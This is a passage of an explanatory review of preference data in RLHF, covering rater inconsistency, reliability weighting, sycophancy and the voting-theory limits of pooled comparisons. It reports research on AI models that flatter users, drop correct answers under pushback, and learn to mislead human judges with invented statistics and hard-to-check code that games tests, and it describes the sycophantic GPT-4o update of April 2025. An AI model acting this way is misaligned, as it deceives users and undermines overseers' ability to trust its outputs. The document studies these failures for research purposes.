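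Non-attitudes are different from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A constructed preference contains some information about what a person values, but it may change with the wording. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, for example, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A.

The paper proposes four tests of whether a rater has a stable preference:

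- The rater judges the same item again later.
- The rater judges the same content in different words.
- The rater sees the same two answers in the opposite order.
- The rater judges several items that involve the same value, such as privacy.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, from 2024, people scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The *PluriHarms* researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. An AI model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle five levels.

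In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

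These proportions describe only cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also used the type of content to classify these cases, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude. It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. The main text reports it in 20% of pairs of similar PRISM items (136 of 683), but an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports it in 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

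Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing the automatic shutdown. In four other pairs, where one request was clearly worse, people rated the milder one more harmful by over 15 points about 8% of the time.

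This measures how well people agree with themselves, so it is not comparable with the 73% for InstructGPT's raters. It also rests on only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent or worse. Scores are also less stable than choices. A person might score one answer 60 today and 80 next week, but prefer it to the same alternative both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that many RLHF tasks are like this. They are mainly concerned with judgements about harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value. No automatic check can replace the rater in these areas.

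### What does filtering remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing either half moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated votes by five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent raters changed 17 labels, or 11% of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent raters changed 11. The 18.6% appears to combine both sets of changes, although a developer would apply only the first filter. Labels also change more easily in this dataset because it contains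 so many borderline requests.

The paper's measure of consistency has a more serious problem. It compares the variance of a person's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, with that of randomly chosen ratings by the same person, and counts a high ratio as inconsistency. But some prompts within a theme really are worse than others, so a consistent person's ratings could vary too.

Suppose two raters score five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about prevention to a request for methods. One gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The other gives all five 90 but varies more on other themes. The second rater gets a perfect score for consistency, and the filter may remove the first, who paid closer attention to the differences between the prompts.

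This could also partly explain why people with more uniform ratings within a theme tended to be stricter (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But if the measure favours people who rate whole themes as harmful, filtering raters by it would select for blanket caution, and a model trained on the remaining ratings might refuse more harmless requests.

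Filtering could also remove particular groups of people if they were less consistent than others. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while men, more educated people and liberals gave lower ones. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency. The filter would therefore keep roughly the same mix of people but still remove many lenient judgements, some of which may reflect real differences in values. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering on these measures produces a better reward model.

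### When raters ask a chatbot

Some raters do not make the judgements themselves. Mercor caught contractors using AI, but these cases do not show how common the practice is, and ordinary quality checks may miss it.

Using a chatbot can make raters appear more reliable. Suppose all raters are right 84% of the time and agree with one another on 73% of comparisons. If 30% of them start copying the same chatbot, which is also right 84% of the time, those raters will always agree with one another. Overall agreement rises to 76%, but accuracy doesn't change. Voting also becomes less useful. A majority of three independent raters would be right 93% of the time, but if all three copy the chatbot, they are right only 84% of the time.

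Repeating items may also fail to expose raters who let a chatbot choose for them, because the chatbot can give the same answer twice. A better test would use pairs that most people judge correctly but popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly made the chatbots' mistakes would be worth investigating. Vendors would have to replace the pairs as chatbots improved.

### Which remedies work?

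Using raters with more expertise does not necessarily increase agreement. In the summarising project, the researchers agreed with one another no more than ordinary raters did. InstructGPT's test group had not taken the screening test that the training raters passed, yet its members agreed with one another more often, perhaps because they judged easier pairs. Expertise should help more when the choice depends on a fact. Someone who knows nothing about reactors has little basis for judging whether a request about boron is dangerous, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing such ratings with an expert's. Some work is too difficult even for experts to judge unaided.

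Some evidence suggests that better training makes raters more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. These raters agreed with researchers far more than raters in the GPT-2 project had, although the team also changed other parts of the process.

Removing doubtful data worked less well. When the team left out raters who often disagreed with others, the reward model did not improve. Raters' low-confidence choices were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. One would expect this if most errors are random, since a choice that is right 65% of the time still contains some information.

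Reliability weighting keeps doubtful judgements but gives them less influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first estimate the correct choice for each pair from the raters' votes. They then estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error, use those error rates to revise the estimated choices, and repeat both steps until the results settle.

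The method can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and two who are each right 90% of the time choose B. If ties are impossible and both answers start out equally likely to be better, the probability that B is better is 96%.

A second part of the method reduces the effect of contested pairs on DPO training. It calculates s, which is 1 if all the raters agree and 0 if their votes, weighted by reliability, split evenly. It then multiplies the loss for that pair by

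½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as s/λ grows, and λ sets how quickly it rises. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and never exceeds 1, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one. In the example above, the three weaker raters and the two stronger ones have the same total weight, 1.8. The method therefore gives the pair the minimum multiplier, even though it is 96% sure of the answer.

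Huang and colleagues report that their method outperformed standard training methods on alignment benchmarks. The method needs several judgements per pair, which many developers do not collect. It also estimates raters' reliability from how well their choices fit together, so it can treat a shared bias as correct. If four of five raters usually prefer the longer answer, the method will probably rate the fifth as unreliable.

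Asking raters for written reasons might expose such a bias, because a developer could see that someone had praised an answer only for its detail. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters space to explain their decisions. Agreement rose to 95% after researchers talked through their comparisons, which suggests that stating reasons can settle many disputes. But those researchers were talking with colleagues, whereas a rater working alone can pick an answer on impulse and make up a good reason afterwards.

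Repeated items are the cheapest of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch only severe problems, because a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time could easily match on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 repeats.

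Stiennon and colleagues used a related check on raters as a group. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those from a single fixed model, so a shift in the results would show that raters' standards were changing. The results stayed roughly constant, but constant results can still be biased. A rater who always picks the longer answer, for example, would judge every repeated item the same way.

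## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

Training on human feedback rewards answers that people approve of at the time they judge them. People usually approve of better answers, but they can also approve of a worse one because they cannot see a mistake or because they enjoy being agreed with. They can also change their minds later. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may give a thumbs-up to enthusiastic encouragement and regret the decision six months later, but only the thumbs-up is in the training data.

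A common result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate or warranted. A sycophantic model may accept a false claim, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a poor poem because the user wrote it. Higher scores for agreement during training are enough to cause this, even if the model has no wish to please.

### What did early preference data reward?

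In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, the researchers responded to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell even when the user only hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

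To find out whether human judgements had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected in 2022. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that had not been used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

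Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The method can separate the effect of agreement only from the effects of the other 22 features, and it relies on GPT-4 to recognise all 23.

The effect on trained models was mixed. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When the reward model picked the best of several answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of options grew, up to 32. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and its feedback became more biased towards their opinions. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic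 when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared truthful replies with persuasive sycophantic ones that a reward model had each picked from 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may partly be because it gives more detailed replies higher scores. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

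Crowd workers showed the same pattern, choosing explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so the replies could mislead them. But they were judging replies to somebody else's mistaken belief, so there was little opportunity to flatter them.

### When does training amplify sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effects can go in either direction. They start from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β). Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. Let m_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m_correct the average over the answers that correct the user. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

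p × m_agree / (p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct)

Subtracting p gives the change:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / (p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct)

Agreement becomes more common if m_agree is larger than m_correct, and less common if it is smaller. For example, if raters prefer agreement by 55% to 45%, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues found, agreeing answers score 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4.

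| Answers that agree before training | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 88% |

A model that almost never accepts the false belief is largely safe from this effect, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero. The risk is greatest on questions where the model accepts the false belief about half the time.

Strong training can also have the opposite effect to weak training. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming, score 1.5. Agreement scores worse on average, so a developer who checks only the averages would expect training to reduce it. If half the answers agree at the start, weak training (β = 2) does reduce that share, to 48%. But strong training (β = 0.5) raises it to 70%, because the exponential gives the few high scores so much weight.

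The tilt in the reward comes from the comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the tilt that matters under weak training is the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers. This average can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The score gap is about 0.2 in favour of agreement in each of the nine pairs and 2.9 in favour of correction in the tenth, so the average favours correction by about 0.1.

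Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt using public reward models and questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

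A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version that had received only supervised fine-tuning. This can happen even if correction is favoured on most questions, because large changes on a few questions can outweigh small changes on many. However, the researchers had instructed the model to agree or correct, so these answers may not resemble the ones it would write without that instruction.

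Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief in the prompt and so to mistake agreement for accuracy. They did not test this. The conjecture would apply to users who rate replies to their own messages, and to paid raters who both hold a conversation and judge it.

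### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training made a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

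The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

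| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, if at all, but people approved of them more. When a model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, people judging its reading answers were wrong more than half the time. They still used the full three minutes, and they spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier.

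The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. In one case it backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics about open-access publishing, which a judge cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code that people could check only by running tests, and the code often passed every test they wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's clearer program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a person tried.

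Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the set-up caused much of this. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward models never received the passage. The policy could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so learning to sound persuasive was almost the only way to raise the score.

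They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

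Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges also lack time to check long documents. But the original paper does not mention this and presents the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The people in the original study were still misled, so the experiment is good evidence that training can make errors more persuasive when the reward cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but weak evidence about how often this happens when both models have the information they need.

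### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a public product came from users' feedback. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, the company tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one of these updates went wrong.

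The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Reinforcement learning already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and each reward's influence depended on its relative weight.

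Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release checks did not include a test for it. The company weighed a few people's impressions against favourable test results and decided to release the model.

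The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

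OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, a fuller and more cautious account dated 2 May, gives an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

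The thumbs-up reward was therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI could have measured each change's contribution directly by retraining the model without that change, but neither account reports such an experiment. The favourable A/B test result is easier to explain. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether it has become more useful or only more agreeable.

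### Why do users reward agreement?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how agreeable advice affects the people who receive it. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply from an AI model that sided either with them or with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

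| Effect of the agreeable model, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (scale of 1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (scale of 1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the agreeable model more, and called it objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Many apparently mistook its support for an independent opinion. A developer who collected ratings at the end of these conversations would therefore have rewarded the version that left people less willing to apologise.

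The study compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told they had acted badly. In the second experiment, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not track what people did later. The 2026 version in *Science* adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, and reports that even a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

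### How sycophantic are newer models?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did (49% in the *Science* version). On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. But the researchers made the models choose between "at fault" and "not at fault", so random guessing would have cleared the poster 50% of the time. The 51% figure could therefore reflect poor judgement as well as sycophancy.

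In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, from the base model through each available stage of post-training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. When the user named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely.

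This ties the habit to post-training as a whole, not only to learning from preferences. Imitating example conversations may be enough to start it, which would fit with Sharma and colleagues finding sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. But base models have not learned to act as one side of a conversation, so their persistence may not mean quite the same thing as a post-trained model's.

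Neither study covers the flagship models of late 2026. The different tests also cannot be combined into one ranking, because a model can stick to its answer to a question about rice production when challenged and still tell a user that a cruel message to a friend was fine. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticized researchers for not examining how people perceive the answers.

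### What reduces sycophancy?

One remedy is to change the reward model's instructions. When Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, the same Claude 2 reward model picked less sycophantic answers. On the misconceptions, it still did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Choosing from 4,096 answers, the ideal judge still picked a sycophantic one for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, while the unmodified reward model did so for about 75%.

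Another remedy is to subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which such a penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Their own contribution is a formula for the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with a false belief more common:

penalty = β × log(m_agree / m_correct)

If this value is negative, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, subtracting the penalty from the score of every agreeing answer lowers m_agree to equal m_correct, so the share of agreeing answers stays where it was before training. In the example with a few charming answers and β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.43, which brings agreement back from 70% to 50%. The correction cannot reduce sycophancy below its starting level, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a model with it.

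The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, because a model penalized for all agreement would learn to contradict people who are right. The developer needs to know which beliefs are false, as well as which answers endorse them. An AI judge or a small trained classifier could detect endorsement, but it would have trouble with a reply that supports a belief only by leaving out facts. As with any learned reward, the policy could also learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

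Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by rewarding correctness directly when they can check the answer. In the study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on the true answers became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. Developers can't check advice about a quarrel in this way. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It wrote its two accounts within days of the withdrawal, too early to report whether these changes worked.

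Suppressing one form of sycophancy may also leave others in place if different internal processes produce similar-looking answers. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed forms across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the answers identified the form 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three forms perfectly from its 14th layer onwards.

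## What do pooled comparisons leave out?

A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not how much the difference mattered to them. Suppose 60% of people find answer A better by 1 unit of benefit, and the other 40% find answer B better by 5 units. If everyone chooses without error, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But giving everyone B instead of A would change the average benefit by

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units

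so B is better on average.

More comparisons would only measure the 60% more precisely. The same 60% could also come from a population whose minority prefers B by just 0.1 units, in which case A is better on average by 0.56 units. The two populations produce identical data, so no training method can distinguish them. Because post-training amplifies weak preferences, a policy trained with β = 0.1 that started out giving both answers equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time.

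In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a more realistic case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes its answers slightly better for most customers, but poorer students lose information they need to tell whether they can afford college.

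### A reward model as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. In the table, five raters rank three answers.

| Ranking | Raters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
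|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins on points, although three of the five raters prefer A to B and three prefer A to C. If every rater judges every pair, an answer's points equal the number of comparisons it wins. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives the same order, with scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

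This happens because the reward model's loss is lowest when the number of wins it predicts for each answer matches the actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The analogy to an election is weaker for real post-training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast range of answers, and the model changes as developers collect data.

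B may well be the best answer on average if A's three supporters barely prefer A to B, but the rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The Borda count uses only an answer's position on each person's list, so a first choice that would change someone's life counts no more than any other first choice. Pooled comparisons rank answers by average benefit if people's benefits vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. The Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition, because its value varies far more from person to person than the value of most advice.

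The outcome also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters claimed to like B least, A would win with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might if a developer trained a model on their ratings.

### Can comparisons fail when everyone agrees?

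Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that a similar loss can occur even if all raters have the same preferences. They treat a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it has to use the same one for many. In their analogy to voting, the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

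They assume the developer has unlimited computing power and can get an error-free comparison of any two strategies on any prompt, at any point in training. The table shows an example based on theirs, with made-up values for the benefit of each strategy. The model can't tell the three prompts apart and must choose one strategy for all of them.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
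| Benefit on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Benefit on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Benefit on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total benefit | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total benefit, but the Borda count selects A. Voting theorists would call C a compromise candidate because it does well on every prompt without being the best choice for any of them.

The general result is that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of strategies. The proof sorts prompts into groups that the model cannot easily distinguish, then picks a goal that requires a different strategy for each group. It applies when there are far more possible prompts than strategies. Because the goal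 is chosen to be as difficult as possible, the theorem shows that no comparison-only method avoids this loss for every goal, but it doesn't show that ordinary training loses this much.

### Why reasoning may suffer more

Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning is often a compromise candidate. Backtracking, which means stopping to recheck or abandon a line of thought, helps a model solve more hard problems but only lengthens its answers to easy ones. The model can't reliably tell in advance which problems need it, so the best policy may be to backtrack often. In their analysis, Gemini 2.0 Pro classified most of the backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, as unnecessary.

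A rater who sees one problem at a time may therefore prefer the direct answer. To test this, the researchers picked two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a rater, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with InstructGPT's instructions for raters and with a short request to pick the better answer.

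A rater can usually tell from a single answer whether an email is polite or whether a model has refused to help with a crime. This could help explain why RLHF worked well for instruction following and safety, while the large gains in reasoning came from automatic checks, which don't penalise a correct answer for the indirect steps that led to it.

The experiment used no human raters, so it is weak evidence about them. It also included only pairs in which both answers were correct, which excludes cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. On a hard problem, a competent rater would see that the careful answer was right and the direct one wrong. Developers can also tell raters not to penalise backtracking, but Zhao and colleagues note that this requires knowing beforehand which habits are useful.

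### Asking how much it matters

Developers can recover some of the lost information by changing what they ask raters. The simplest change is to have raters declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. In the example with three strategies, suppose raters treat a difference of 0.1 as a tie and each tied strategy gets half a point. C then gets 4.5 points, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so the best strategy wins. Zhao and colleagues expect ties to help only where a coarse idea of success is good enough. They think adding a small amount of data on the strength of preferences is more promising, for example by having raters flag especially poor answers. In theory, the number of such judgements needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of log m.

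Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives these two improvements equal weight because people choose them equally often. When raters price each improvement, training can prioritize correcting the medical error.

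Five raters gave prices for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and reported that pricing a pair took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This advantage is partly to be expected, because only the first model had learned from prices. The researchers also report that training on prices improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of answers to user requests.

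Prices are less useful for settling disagreements between people, because a rich person may offer more for a minor improvement than a poor student would for information about a grant. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for such differences by dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation. But if 40% of people really care five times as much as the others about everything, this adjustment removes that difference too, and A wins again in the opening example. The researchers wanted to learn the preferences of one party, the model's developer, so they were not trying to solve this problem.

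### When inconsistent choices help

People's errors can reveal how strongly they feel, because people choose inconsistently between answers they value almost equally. Suppose everyone in the opening example follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The people who prefer A by 1 unit choose it 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 5 units choose A less than 1% of the time. A then wins only 44% of all comparisons, so B, the better answer, comes out ahead.

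Pooled comparisons don't always favor the option that is better on average. If 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5, B is better by 0.8 units on average, but A wins 51% of the comparisons. This happens because someone who already chooses B 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often, however much more it matters to them.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit this can cost. They put each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number c. A high c means that people are consistent. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any method there are cases in which the best single policy gives people more benefit on average than the trained one by a factor of about

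(c/2) × (e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1)

| c | How often people choose an answer that is better by 1 | Unavoidable worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 |

The worst case gets worse when raters are more consistent, because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on inconsistency at all. A developer would need to know exactly how inconsistency relates to the strength of a preference, and cannot check this when the data contains only one judgement per pair.

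Some methods get closer to this limit than others. With a KL limit on the policy, the loss from RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with c. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) keeps the loss to the factor in the table. It chooses a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. With the five raters in the voting table, it would always give answer A, which beats both rivals. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A by equal margins, it would give each answer a third of the time. NLHF is a social-choice method, which means it borrows a rule designed for group decisions. It needs only ordinary comparisons, which don't show whether A's supporters care less than B's.

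### How much do people's preferences differ?

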